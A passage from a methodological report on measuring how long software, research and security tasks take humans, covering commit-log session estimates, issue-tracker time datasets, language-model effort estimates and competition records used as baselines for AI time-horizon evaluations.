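A cruder method treats calendar time as working time, which can greatly overstate effort. *OSS effort estimation using software features similarity and developer activity-based metrics* (Kapur and Sodhi, 2021) estimated the effort behind about 13,000 GitHub repositories by multiplying the number of developers by the average time a release took. If 20 people each contribute one four-hour afternoon to a release that takes three months, they work 80 hours, but the formula gives 60 person-months, or more than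 10,000 hours.

### Defects in the record

All of these methods need a log that shows the commits as they were originally made, but teams often rewrite it. Many squash (combine) all the commits in a pull request into one before merging it into the main code. If the developer in the worked example had squashed the day's five commits into one, the session method would count only the 30-minute lead-in instead of 3 h 25 min. It would also count 30 minutes for three weeks of work squashed into one commit.

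*Estimating Software Contribution Time from Git and GitHub Metadata* (Stenzel, 2026) extends Buchner and Riehle's method with a way to recover the original commits from GitHub, where they sometimes survive. For each merged pull request, the program fetches the original commits and looks for them in the main history. If it finds them unchanged, the team merged them normally. If it finds the same changes under new identifiers, the team replayed the commits one by one. If it finds neither, the team squashed them into one commit, which the program replaces with the originals. The program can't recover commits that a developer squashed on their own computer before uploading, because GitHub never received the originals.

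Stenzel also removed commits that change nothing and adjusted for time zones and shared authorship. In tests on two public repositories, the improved version produced over 24% fewer implausibly long times. But Stenzel also had no recorded hours to check the estimates against, so the remaining ones may still be far from the actual times.

Rebasing, which replays commits on top of a newer version of the code, causes a related problem because it gives every replayed commit a new committer date, often within seconds of the next. For this reason, *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022), a study of how fixes spread between copies of cryptocurrency software, concluded that one can't read accurate times from the history of a copy. Git normally keeps the author date, and Stenzel cites advice from Flint and colleagues to prefer it wherever developers rewrite history. But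 if a developer keeps amending one commit for three days, the author date still shows when the first version was made. Developers can also rewrite a history after a researcher has measured it, which *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) mentions as a threat to reproducibility, so an evaluator should keep a copy of the log.

Inaccurate clocks are a smaller worry. *Constructing Temporal Networks of OSS Programming Language Ecosystems* (2023) notes that timestamps come from the developer's own computer, which may be set wrong. But a clock that is always an hour fast doesn't affect the session method, which uses only the gaps between timestamps. Absurd dates are easy to find. For example, the history of the Go programming language begins with a commit dated 1972, apparently as a joke, according to *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (2020). Such dates are also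 rare; in *The Empirical Commit Frequency Distribution of Open Source Projects* (2014), fewer than one timestamp in a thousand was impossibly early or late.

Imported code is a more serious problem, because a team may work privately for months and then publish everything in one commit, which the session method counts as one lead-in. Teams that move from an older version-control system keep their commits but may lose some of the information attached to them. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) found that many old commits in Apache Software Foundation projects had no time zone, and it used only the commits made after each project's move. A missing time zone has little effect on the measured gaps between commits, but it makes any rule that depends on local nighttime unusable. Imports are one reason to choose a feature that the team began and finished within the log instead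 of a whole project.

Reading and design leave no commits. An engineer who studies the code and sketches a solution on Monday and Tuesday, then makes the first commit on Wednesday afternoon, is credited with half an hour for the three days. The lead-in is supposed to cover such work, but it is the same for a routine morning as for the start of a hard problem. Kapur and Sodhi cite an estimate that writing source code takes more than a quarter of total development effort, which leaves room for much other work. Testing and debugging between commits do count if the gaps are short enough. Work that the team later undid also counts. *Library Adoption Dynamics in Software Teams* (2020) gives the example of a developer who commits new code on Wednesday and on Friday returns the project to Monday's version. The Wednesday commit stays in the log, but a language model that estimated the hours from the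 final code change would miss that work.

Measuring each project separately can double-count hours when a developer works on several at once. Suppose someone commits to project A at 10:00 and 12:00 and to project B at 11:00 and 13:00. Measured separately and without lead-ins, each project gets two hours, four in total, although only three hours passed. Pooling all of a person's commits first, then assigning each gap to the project whose commit ends it, corrects this and gives A one hour and B two. Stenzel's program does this by measuring the gaps for each author before it separates the projects. For an open-source contributor with a day job, however, most of the other commits are probably private and therefore unavailable to pool.

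Pooling several authors' commits before estimating their hours can inflate the total. Suppose commits up to three hours apart count as one session, and each session gets an extra 30 minutes for work done before its first commit. If Anna commits at 10:00 and 17:00, she has two sessions totaling one hour. If Ben commits at 12:30 and 15:00, he has one session of three hours. Their total is four hours, but pooling the four commits produces a single session of seven and a half hours. Even a correct total is in person-hours. Three people who work 40 hours each put in 120 person-hours, but one person working alone might need fewer because there is nobody to coordinate with, or more because they lack a colleague's expertise.

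Author names in the log also need checking. Robles and colleagues found 1,840 author identities in OpenStack that belonged to 1,410 people. Unless such identities are matched, their method would count someone with 24 commits split evenly between two email addresses as two full-time developers. Automated programs made almost a quarter of OpenStack's commits, and the researchers removed these before setting the threshold.

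### Which method suits which scale

No log-based method is reliable for a task of a few hours. Such a task has only one or two sessions, so the lead-in makes up much of the total (almost a third in the worked example), and a single squashed commit can erase the rest. Commissioned attempts at such short tasks are also cheap, so there is little reason to use logs.

The session method is most useful for projects of several days to several weeks. It needs one or two developers who commit many times a day, an unsquashed history that includes the start of the work, and some assurance that people wrote the code. Over dozens of sessions, the errors from misjudged gaps partly cancel, but an error in the lead-in doesn't, because it shifts every session in the same direction. An evaluator should therefore report totals for several cutoffs and lead-ins instead of a single figure. If the Atari log is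 typical, the method can distinguish a 160-hour project from a 40-hour one but not from a 100-hour one.

Buchner and Riehle's rules are better suited to estimating how a department divided a year of work among its projects. An analyst who knows the payroll could convert those shares into approximate person-months for each project. The rules are a poor choice for a single task because they use a flat rate of four hours, especially if the developer commits only every few days.

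The commit threshold can give a rough estimate, in person-years, of the effort behind a system that hundreds of people built over several years, but it is too coarse for the far smaller tasks that evaluators currently set. In OpenStack, one commit by a part-time contributor counts as half a person-month, or about 87 hours. Even in MediaWiki, which has the highest threshold, a commit counts as about 29 hours. A 160-hour task would amount to about two commits in OpenStack, so the method can't be used to distinguish it from a task half or twice as long.

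## Issue trackers, time sheets and estimates by language models

A researcher using a commit log has to infer working hours from the gaps between saved changes. Many teams also keep an issue tracker, a program that lists bugs to fix and features to build, and some log the hours they spend on each entry, called an issue or a ticket. A ticket with logged hours could be especially useful to an evaluator because it also describes what the worker had to do. But most public collections of tickets leave out the logged hours, and a ticket can show other numbers that look like a task length.

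### One ticket, three durations

A ticket may record the time from opening to closing, the hours the worker logged, and an estimate that someone made before the work began. Only the logged hours measure active work. The time from opening to closing is calendar time, and the estimate is a forecast.

The estimated, logged and elapsed times for a task can differ enormously. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) describes ten years of tickets from Software in Partnership (SiP), a company that made insurance software. One early ticket asked for a flag on a message screen. The developer estimated 14 hours, started on 26 February 2004, and finished on 11 January 2005 with 1.75 hours logged. The elapsed time was 320 days, or roughly 1,600 working hours at the seven hours a day that SiP counted. An evaluator would put the task's length at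 less than two hours using the logged time, two working days using the estimate, or most of a year using the elapsed time.

Jones and Cullum don't explain the delay on this ticket, but Cullum, who ran the company, says work was often delayed because clients changed their priorities after a release and the developers put unfinished work on hold. SiP's tracker had no way to record a pause.

Calendar time overstates the work in a task even when nobody puts it on hold. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) describes a task done in one session of 81 minutes and another of 131 minutes the next day. Its dates show two days, but the work took about three and a half hours. Nichols, who coached teams like the ones in that dataset, found that people normally spent only 10 to 20 hours a week on tracked tasks, because meetings, support work and interruptions took up the rest. At that rate, a task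 with 40 active hours would take two to four weeks.

An evaluator could easily mistake calendar time for working time in TAWOS, a collection of 508,963 issues from 44 open-source projects. *A Versatile Dataset of Agile Open Source Software Projects* (2022), which introduced it, lists a field called "Total_Effort_Time", a proxy for effort based on changes in an issue's status. If a developer marks an issue as in progress at 16:00 on Friday and as resolved at 10:00 on Monday, the interval is 66 hours, although the work may have taken two. About 14% of the issues also have an estimate in story points, which teams use to rate tasks relative to one another. Story points don't convert to hours unless the team also tracked its time.

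TAWOS is typical in this respect. Jones notes on his blog, The Shape of Code, that public issue datasets contain many estimates and only a handful of recorded working times. He adds that some researchers train language models on human estimates and then grade them by how closely they match other human estimates rather than the actual times.

### How people log their hours

SiP's data are one of the exceptions. They cover 10,266 tasks by 22 developers from 2004 to 2014. A single developer did 86% of the tasks, and 51% began and ended on the same day, though estimates ranged up to hundreds of hours. The tracker had a timer, but the developers kept forgetting to turn it on or off, so they usually entered their hours at the end of the day. Each had to account for seven hours a day, and the system sent increasingly urgent emails from 5 p.m. to anyone who hadn't. This rule made it hard to leave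 work out, but it probably also led people to add spare half-hours to whichever ticket was open.

The CESAW data come from 247 people on 45 projects between 2010 and 2017, including some safety-critical avionics projects. They timed their work with an electronic stopwatch, producing 203,621 time entries for 61,817 tasks. Jones suspects that some of the very long entries come from people who finished a task but didn't stop the clock until they went home or until the next day, but only 0.27% of entries suggest six hours or more of continuous work. About 1% of tasks have a start date later than their end date, which is another reason to use the stopwatch times rather than durations calculated from the dates.

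CESAW is roughly a tenth of the SEA Data Warehouse, which the Software Excellence Alliance released in 2026. The warehouse covers 679,904 tasks in 1,211 projects, according to The Shape of Code's *Project implementation time savings using coding agents* (2026). People logged an average of 3.2 hours on each day they worked on one of these projects, perhaps because they spent the rest of the day on projects outside the collection. An evaluator who counted each of those days as eight hours would overstate the work by a factor of 2.5. Projects with the same number of person-hours differed tenfold in how many days they lasted.

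A ticket's logged hours can be accurate but cover more than one task. One SiP ticket has an estimate of 14 hours and a log of 112.64 hours because the developer opened it for a recurring chore, never closed it, and kept adding hours to it. An evaluator who sorted the tickets by logged hours to find tasks of several weeks would probably find this one near the top. Long tickets, unlike short ones, therefore need a check that all the hours went into one result.

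Logged hours also partly depend on the estimates. In The Shape of Code's analysis of 8,252 SiP tasks, logged hours exactly equaled the estimate for 37%. Some developers may have worked faster or slower to hit the estimate, and others may have rounded their hours to match it. If rounding was common, the SiP data make the estimates look more accurate than they were.

| Dataset | Tasks | Source of hours | Is the finished work public? |
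|---|---|---|---|
| SiP, from Jones and Cullum | 10,266 | Entered by developers, usually at the end of the day | No |
| CESAW, from Jones and Nichols | 61,817 | Stopwatch | No |
| TAWOS | 508,963 | None; only intervals between status changes | Yes, open source |
| JOSSE, from Alhamed and Storer | Not compared here | Actual effort recorded for every issue | Yes, open source |

The last column matters because an evaluator needs to know what the work was as well as how many hours it took. Nichols points out that the CESAW data don't describe the product or what the team counted as done, and he can't release the reports that would explain this, because they would identify the companies. In the dataset that Alhamed and Storer (2022, *JOSSE*) assembled from the Apache, JBoss and Spring open-source projects, every issue has a task description and a figure for actual effort, and 19% also have an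 expert's estimate. The commercial datasets can't supply tasks, but they can show how far an estimate is likely to be from the hours later logged.

### What developers' estimates are worth

For SiP, Jones fitted this curve:

hours logged = 1.1 × (hours estimated)^0.87

An estimate of one hour corresponds to 1.1 logged hours, and an estimate of 100 hours to about 60. Developers tended to underestimate tasks they expected to take less than about two hours and to overestimate longer ones. Tasks estimated at 100 hours took 63 hours on average, but their geometric mean, the kind of average METR uses, was 38 hours. An evaluator who used the estimate as the task length would therefore overstate it by a factor of 2.6.

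Cullum says the company deliberately added 5–20% to its estimates because clients minded late delivery far more than early delivery. A buffer of that size can't explain a factor of 2.6. Random error probably explains more of it, because many tasks with very high estimates have them only because someone guessed too high.

The curve describes the average, and individual tasks vary widely around it. In the SiP data, the logged hours are between half and double the estimate about two-thirds of the time, and between a quarter and four times the estimate about 95% of the time. The range is wider in CESAW, where the curve is

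minutes logged = 1.5 × (minutes estimated)^0.85

and explains 52% of the variation in the logged times, compared with just over 70% for SiP.

Estimates for larger pieces of work were less biased if they were the sum of many small ones. The CESAW teams divided each project into components and each component into tasks, such as designing, coding and reviewing. When Jones added up the tasks in each component, the exponent rose from 0.85 to 0.94 and the multiplier fell slightly, to 1.4. With these values, a 40-hour estimate for a component corresponds to about 35 logged hours. The single-task formula would give about 19 hours, although CESAW has few tasks that long. Because high and low guesses partly cancel when added together, an old project plan that lists fifty small estimates is likely to be a better guide to the total than one figure for the whole project.

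### Language models reading tickets

Few old projects have a detailed plan, so researchers have tried asking language models for the missing estimates. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (November 2025) used Claude to estimate how long people would need for the work in 100,000 conversations. To check how accurate such estimates were, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 open-source project tickets that each had both a developer's estimate and a tracked completion time.

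Anthropic reported two kinds of correlation between the estimates and the tracked times. A rank correlation shows only whether the estimates put the tasks in the right order. A correlation on logarithms also reflects how many times longer one task is than another. A perfect score is 1 for both.

| Estimator | Rank correlation | Correlation on logs |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
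| Claude Sonnet 4.5, after ten examples with their true times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic called Claude's estimates only slightly worse than the developers'. That is fair for how well Claude ranked the tasks by length, but generous for how well it predicted the lengths themselves. If you correct the estimates with the best-fitting straight line on a log scale, a correlation of r leaves √(1 − r²) of the original spread in task lengths unexplained. That is 74% for the developers and 89% for Claude, so knowing Claude's estimate reduces the spread by only about a tenth.

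Claude had a harder task than the developers because it saw a title and a description, while they knew the code and had seen how long similar tickets took. The prompt also told Claude to give a number without explaining it. An evaluator with an old project could also show the model the finished code and use a much newer model. However, the tickets were public, so some of them, perhaps including their logged times, may have been in Claude's training data. In that case, the result would overstate how well Claude could estimate.

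Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, whereas developers in the SiP data overestimated long tasks. The two findings are compatible because the first groups tasks by actual time and the second by estimated time. Tasks with the longest estimates include many that happened to go faster than expected, and tasks with the longest actual times include many that happened to run over. Random error alone can produce both patterns. Claude's estimates were also much more compressed than the developers', so even a large difference in length between two tasks tended to produce only a modest difference between their estimates.

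Compression would make time horizons appear to grow more slowly than they do. Suppose, for example, that a model estimates 2 × t^0.6 hours for a task that really takes t hours. Its estimates would be 2 hours for a one-hour task, 8 for a 10-hour task and 32 for a 100-hour task. If AI systems' horizons grew tenfold, from 10 hours to 100, they would appear to grow only fourfold. A true doubling time of 89 days would appear to be 148 days.

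### Timing ordinary work as it happens

Logged hours are easier to trust if someone arranges to collect them before the work starts. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that did this with 16 developers. The developers listed real issues in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI tools, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it. They worked much as they normally would and usually recorded their screens. For each issue, they reported how long they worked before a colleague reviewed the code and how long they worked afterwards.

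The trial covered 246 issues, which took 2.0 hours on average. It combined advantages of archival records and commissioned attempts. The work was real, and in most cases a reviewer from the project decided when it was good enough, and the researchers also knew who had used AI and could compare the reported hours with a recording. For this prospective timing, METR paid $150 an hour, or about $74,000 for roughly 490 hours of work.

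Only the 110 issues that developers did without AI can serve as human baselines, and these developers knew the code extremely well. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times for these issues and 0.64 for the issues done with AI. The developers were fairly good at telling long issues from short ones, even though they were wrong about the effect of AI.

The trial became known for finding that AI tools made these developers 19% slower. That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date, but the developers' beliefs about their speed are still relevant to estimating how long finished work would have taken without AI. After the trial, they thought that AI had reduced their time by 20%. If an issue needs 10 hours without AI, it would take 11.9 hours with AI at the trial's average slowdown. A developer who had just finished that issue and believed in a 20%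 saving would estimate 11.9 / 0.8, or 14.9 hours, without AI, which is almost 50% too long.

Becker and colleagues asked participants to choose issues that would take at most two hours, or to divide longer ones. If a ten-hour issue is split into five parts, the data contain five short task times but no measurement of the ten-hour task as a whole. Repeating the trial on longer issues would be difficult because many developers now decline to work without AI.

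### Estimates from finished code

Most old projects have no logged hours or forecasts, but their code survives. An evaluator can show the code to an experienced engineer or a language model and ask how long a person would have taken to write it. Unlike counting commit sessions, this method still works when a team has squashed its commit history.

In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied the method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch AI wanted to know whether OpenAI's engineers were producing more work per day than anyone could without AI. The analysis covered 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each estimated the hours for every pull request, and Epoch AI used the median.

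Each model received the title and description, the number of lines changed in each file, the original commit messages and a sample of the changed code. It had to estimate how long one experienced engineer, working alone without AI tools, would need to produce exactly the change that the team merged. The estimate had to include understanding the relevant code and designing, writing, testing and debugging the change, but exclude meetings and waiting for reviewers or automated tests. Copied or machine-generated code counted only for the small effort of adding it.

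The prompt also told the models not to judge effort by the number of lines, because renaming something on 500 lines is quick, while 60 lines of subtle logic can take a day. Each model first described the steps an engineer would take. It then had to estimate the whole job at once instead of adding up the steps, to avoid counting overlapping work twice.

The estimates are unsuitable for METR's scale because the engineer imagined in the prompt already knows the code. METR's baselines come from newcomers, who took far longer than maintainers on the repair jobs that Kwa and colleagues compared. The gap may be smaller for a task of several weeks, because a newcomer learns the code only once. Still, an evaluator who wants times comparable with METR's should ask the model how long a newcomer would take.

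The logs of the three models' estimates had pairwise correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but for the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Correlation ignores scale, which is what matters for a time horizon. If one model estimates 2, 4 and 20 hours for three tasks and another estimates 5, 10 and 50, the correlation is 1, even though the second model's estimates are all 2.5 times the first's.

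Taking the median protects against one model that is far off, but it can't remove an error that all three share. If the models estimate 4, 6 and 10 hours for a task that would take 3, the median is double the true time. Language models learn from much of the same text, so shared errors are quite likely.

Epoch AI also found that, on 20 pull requests, letting the models reason at length changed the median estimate by about 10%. Giving them tools and the full code made little further difference. The estimates are therefore stable, but Epoch AI had no measured times to check whether they were accurate. It treats its figures as an upper limit on the time AI saved, partly because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

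### Checking estimates against other estimates

Epoch AI adapted its procedure from one METR tried in February 2026. METR collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One model condensed the transcripts, and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would have needed to produce the successful part of the output. Failed requests and time spent setting up the agent counted as zero.

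METR then compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI, and another person estimated eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. The model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with some larger differences, and were usually longer. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83. With only 34 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.68 to 0.91, and the uncertainty is greater still because only five people made the human estimates.

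Nobody had done these 34 tasks without AI, so the human figures are counterfactual estimates too. METR notes that 0.83 is higher than the correlations in Anthropic's ticket test, but Anthropic compared estimates with tracked times, while METR compared them with other estimates. The table compares the tests. Its figures for SiP and CESAW are the square roots of the share of variation that Jones's curves explain.

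| Who estimated | Compared with | Correlation on logs |
|---|---|---|
| SiP developers, before the work | Logged hours | 0.84 |
| CESAW developers, before the work | Stopwatch times | 0.72 |
| Developers in Anthropic's test | Tracked times | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's test | Tracked times | 0.46 |
| METR's model, from transcripts | 34 human estimates | 0.83 |
| Epoch AI's three models, from code | One another | 0.95–0.98 |

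If the human estimates in METR's check were as good as those of the developers in Anthropic's test, their correlation with the true times would be 0.67. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the humans', so their own correlation with the true times could be anything from 0.14 to 0.97. It would be 0.67 × 0.83, or 0.56, if the model was right only to the extent that it agreed with the humans. It could be lower if the model shared the humans' mistakes and had little else in common with the truth, or higher if the model was right where the humans were wrong.

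There is little independent evidence on how well people judge work they have already finished. In *A surprising retrospective task estimation dataset* (The Shape of Code, 2024), Jones wrote that he knew of no software dataset that tested developers' estimates of how long their completed tasks had taken. METR's staff had a harder question because they had to imagine doing the work differently from how they had done it.

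METR's check doesn't carry over directly to old projects either, as Epoch AI points out about its own study. The model in METR's check could read how the work unfolded, including what the user asked for and which attempts failed. A model that sees only the final code has to guess how hard the solution was to find. A one-line fix may have taken five minutes or three days of searching for the cause.

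### Whether the evidence reaches tasks of weeks

Very little of this evidence concerns single tasks that take one person several weeks. Becker and colleagues asked for issues that would take no more than two hours. Tasks in the SEA Data Warehouse average about one hour of logged time. SiP has some tickets estimated at 100 hours or more, but the longest logs would include catch-all tickets. Epoch AI's models could give a large pull request a long estimate, but no one has timed a person doing the same work without AI.

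Whole projects in CESAW are long enough, ranging from three person-months to three person-years, but teams shared the work. One project of about three person-years involved 28 people, so each person did many small jobs that depended on what the others were doing. One person's jobs may add up to several weeks without forming a task that an evaluator could give to one AI system.

Components are more promising. Projects in the SEA Data Warehouse average 8.4 tasks per component, and at about an hour per task, a typical component is roughly a day's work. Some components are probably much longer, because the ratio varies widely between projects. Adding up the stopwatch times for a large component would give a measured length for a connected piece of work. But the code isn't public, so an evaluator outside the company could use that length only to test ways of estimating.

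An evaluator could also estimate the length of a long project by asking a model how long each pull request took and adding up the answers. Random errors would partly cancel, as they did in the CESAW components, but a consistent overestimate or underestimate would not. If one model's estimates are always 2.5 times another's, a project of 80 pull requests might total 160 hours by the first model's estimates and 64 by the second's. The total could also miss time spent fitting the pieces together, or a first week spent on an approach that was later abandoned.

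Data like JOSSE's would allow a more direct test, if enough of the issues are long. Researchers could select issues with at least 40 logged hours, check that all the hours went into one piece of work, and choose issues from before AI tools were common. They could then ask several models to estimate the hours from the finished code and compare those estimates with the logged hours. Even a few dozen such issues would show whether the models' estimates are on the right scale for long tasks, which neither Epoch AI's agreement between models nor METR's 34 human estimates can establish.

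## Records of research projects and competitions

Competitions leave some of the best public records of skilled work. The organizers publish the rules and the start time, everyone attempts the same problem, and a scoreboard shows who succeeded and how well. Research projects leave papers, notebooks and code, which usually describe the work in more detail but are less precise about how long it took. Neither kind of record normally states how many hours a person worked, so evaluators have mostly used them for other purposes, such as setting a score to beat or ranking tasks by difficulty.

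### First-solve times

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams attack deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string of text, the flag. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, turned 40 challenges from such contests into tasks for AI systems. They rate each task by its first-solve time, the time the first team took to find the flag, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

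The researchers reconstructed first-solve times differently for each contest. For the 12 SekaiCTF tasks, they took the time of the automatic first-solve announcement on the chat service Discord and subtracted the time at which the organizers had released the challenge. They found no such announcements for HackTheBox, the source of 17 tasks, so they used the earliest solve among the eight teams, out of 4,493, that had solved every challenge. Another team may have been faster on any given challenge, so the HackTheBox figures are upper limits on the true first-solve times.

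One of the recorded solve times is partly a guess. Four hours and 52 minutes after HKCert started, its organizers announced that four teams had solved the challenge MOTP. They had released a second batch of challenges at the four-hour mark without listing its contents. Because MOTP was labeled "easy", the researchers assumed it was in the second batch and recorded 52 minutes. If it was in the first batch, the true time is 5.6 times as long.

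Even an exact first-solve time measures elapsed time rather than active hours. If three teammates work on a challenge together for two hours, they put in six person-hours, but the record shows two. If one person spends five hours on other challenges and then one hour on this one, the record shows six.

A first-solve time is also the fastest team's time, whereas a task length should be the time a typical skilled person needs. Suppose solving times are log-normal and vary as much as those of METR's contractors, whose typical spread was a factor of 2.3. The fastest of 10 teams would then usually be about 3.5 times as fast as the median team, the fastest of 100 about 8 times, and the fastest of 1,000 about 14 times. In a contest with 100 serious teams, a 16-hour task would have a first-solve time of about two hours. These ratios can't be used to correct first-solve times, because nobody knows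 how many teams seriously tried each challenge. But the same challenge will tend to have a shorter first-solve time in a contest with thousands of teams than in one with hundreds.

Elapsed time can also overstate how long a task takes, because it includes time when nobody is working. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) compared two ways of measuring time to first success for the 217 teams that solved at least one challenge in a contest. When timing began at the start of the contest, 40 teams fell in the shortest of six time bands and 68 in the longest. When it began at a team's first launch of a challenge, 158 teams fell in the shortest band and 11 in the longest, and the median was about 19 minutes.

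Some published human times are implausible as working time. *AIRTBench* (2025), another set of security challenges, gives 2,439.9 hours for one challenge. That would be 61 weeks of full-time work, so it is almost certainly calendar time (102 days). An easier challenge, which 82% of people solved, took them 41.6 hours on average and took AI models between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. By these figures the models were roughly 1,800 to 6,200 times as fast, but people may have spent much of the 41.6 hours sleeping, at their jobs or on other challenges.

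First-solve times are more useful for ranking tasks by difficulty. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 tests, most attempts succeeded on tasks with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes, and none succeeded on longer ones unless the researchers broke the task into steps. This ranking is only approximate. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) notes that some models scored higher on Cybench's hard challenges than on its medium ones.

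Using first-solve times as task lengths causes more trouble. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, estimated time horizons for hacking from five datasets, including Cybench, which provides first-solve times. Peters agreed with a reader who objected that these are the fastest group's times. Peters had also used them as the main reference point for estimating the lengths of other contest tasks, so the error had probably spread to those estimates. Peters thought the error could be a significant reason why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software.

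Later evaluations of hacking ability rely less on completion times from contests. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, a Lyptus Research study involving ten professional security experts found time horizons of about three hours for two leading models of early 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long an expert would need for each task in its suite of narrow cyber tasks. These estimates may be wrong, but they are meant to reflect an ordinary expert's time rather than a contest winner's.

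### Old leaderboards as rivals

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 75 finished Kaggle competitions. An agent receives the description and the data, trains a model and submits predictions. The researchers compare its score with the final leaderboard, as if it had taken part at the time. Their main measure is the share of attempts that would have won at least a bronze medal, which was 16.9% for OpenAI's o1-preview, the best system they tested.

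Leaderboards show contestants' scores but not how long they worked, so a bronze medalist might have spent ten evenings or a whole summer of full-time work. Contestants often had weeks or months, while the agents had 24 hours. Extra time helped one agent only modestly, raising GPT-4o's medal rate from 8.7% with 24 hours to 11.8% with 100 hours.

Chan and colleagues estimated how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a "sensible solution" to each competition, excluding the time a computer spends training the model. They estimated under 2 hours for 22 competitions, 2 to 10 hours for 38 and more than 10 hours for 15. A medal usually requires much more than a sensible solution, so an evaluator who used these hours as task lengths and counted only medals as successes would greatly underestimate the AI's time horizon.

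The standard for a medal also varies with the number of teams. In a competition with 250 teams, the top 100, or 40%, get at least bronze. With 999 teams, the top 100 still do, but they make up about 10%.

The agents also worked under different conditions from the contestants. Kaggle often keeps its test data secret, so Chan and colleagues made new test sets for many competitions from the public data. Contestants could often submit up to five times a day and see a provisional score, while the agents could only check that their file was valid. But the agents could use methods invented after the competition ended. Chan and colleagues checked that sample and gold-medal submissions got results consistent with the original leaderboards. This check addresses the change in test sets but not the agents' access to newer methods.

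*The FM Agent* (2025) cites its strong MLE-bench results as a sign that the agent can outperform most human machine-learning researchers on specific complex tasks. The competition leaderboards can't support that claim, because they don't show how the agent compares with researchers who have current tools and a reason to keep working. They rank whoever chose to enter, including people who may have submitted once and lost interest, and they record what those people achieved with the tools available at the time.

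In a live contest, everyone works on the same problems with tools from the same year. Anthropic entered Claude in a HackTheBox contest between AI systems and people. Anthropic calculated that Claude, which started late, would have come 22nd of 161 teams if it had started on time. Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes. The conditions weren't equal, because several copies of Claude worked on different challenges at once, but the contest gave a more direct comparison than a leaderboard from years earlier.

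OpenAI's own version of the test, MLE-Bench Revised, no longer ranks models against the human leaderboard. It has 72 problems, some from competitions held in 2025 and 2026, and is described in the 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. OpenAI first has AI systems use a large amount of computing to generate a range of strong solutions, then ranks a model's ordinary solutions against them. This makes it easier to tell strong models apart, but the rank is no longer a human baseline.

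### A chain of records on one problem

In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they reduced the training time from 45 minutes to less than 3. Each record comes with its code, the measured training time and a summary of what changed.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 tasks from 21 successive records. The agent starts with the code of one record and tries to match the next. They left out one record because its gain came entirely from a software update. The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

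score = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

If the old record is 10 minutes, the next is 8 minutes, and the agent reaches 9, the score is 0.5. An agent that beats the next record scores more than 1.

All of the times in this formula are computer time. A record of 8 minutes may have taken its author an afternoon or two months, and the archive doesn't show which. The dates of the records don't help much either. The twenty improvements came over about eleven months, or one every two and a half weeks, but several people may have worked in parallel, and someone may have started on an idea long before the previous record fell. The archive therefore provides a target score that people are known to have reached and a rough ordering of the records by difficulty, since agents tended to do worse on later ones.

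The benchmark also shows how much the length of a research task depends on what the instructions reveal. Without hints, agents built on models from early 2025 recovered less than 20% of the human speed-up on average. With three kinds of description of the next improvement, including pseudocode, the best agent recovered about 46%. The people who set the records had to find the improvement themselves, so even if their hours were available, they would be too high a baseline for the version with hints.

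The agents' results also depended on starting from human code for each record. When the best agent had to build on its own earlier work, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. An evaluator who wants a task of several weeks could therefore ask for a series of records, but the human time would be the combined time of many contributors.

OpenAI uses a similar test with a single H100. The score is the share of the original training time that the model eliminates. According to the system card, the best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes it 3.6 times as fast as the starting code. The card doesn't give the human working time, which isn't needed for this purpose.

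### Where METR borrowed its human times

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, tested whether time horizons were growing outside software. The paper used nine existing benchmarks, data on self-driving cars and METR's own tasks. Few of these sources had the human completion times METR needed, so it combined measurements, annotations and rules of thumb.

| Source of tasks | Source of human times | Kind of evidence |
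|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | Paid attempts, with about 24 of 170 estimated | Mostly measured |
| WebArena (using websites) | Published traces of people doing the tasks | Taken from records |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | Lengths of demonstrations, adjusted for a 72% human success rate | Taken from records and adjusted |
| RLBench (robot arm) | Lengths of demonstrations | Inferred |
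| MATH (contest problems) | 28 attempts by Thomas Kwa of METR | Measured on a small sample |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Average of two experts' annotations | Annotated |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Annotators' estimates | Estimated |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | Kwa's approximate times on similar puzzles: 8, 20 and 40 minutes | Inferred |
| Mock AIME (mathematics exam) | The exam's time limit, divided among the questions | Inferred |
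| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Length of the video | Inferred |
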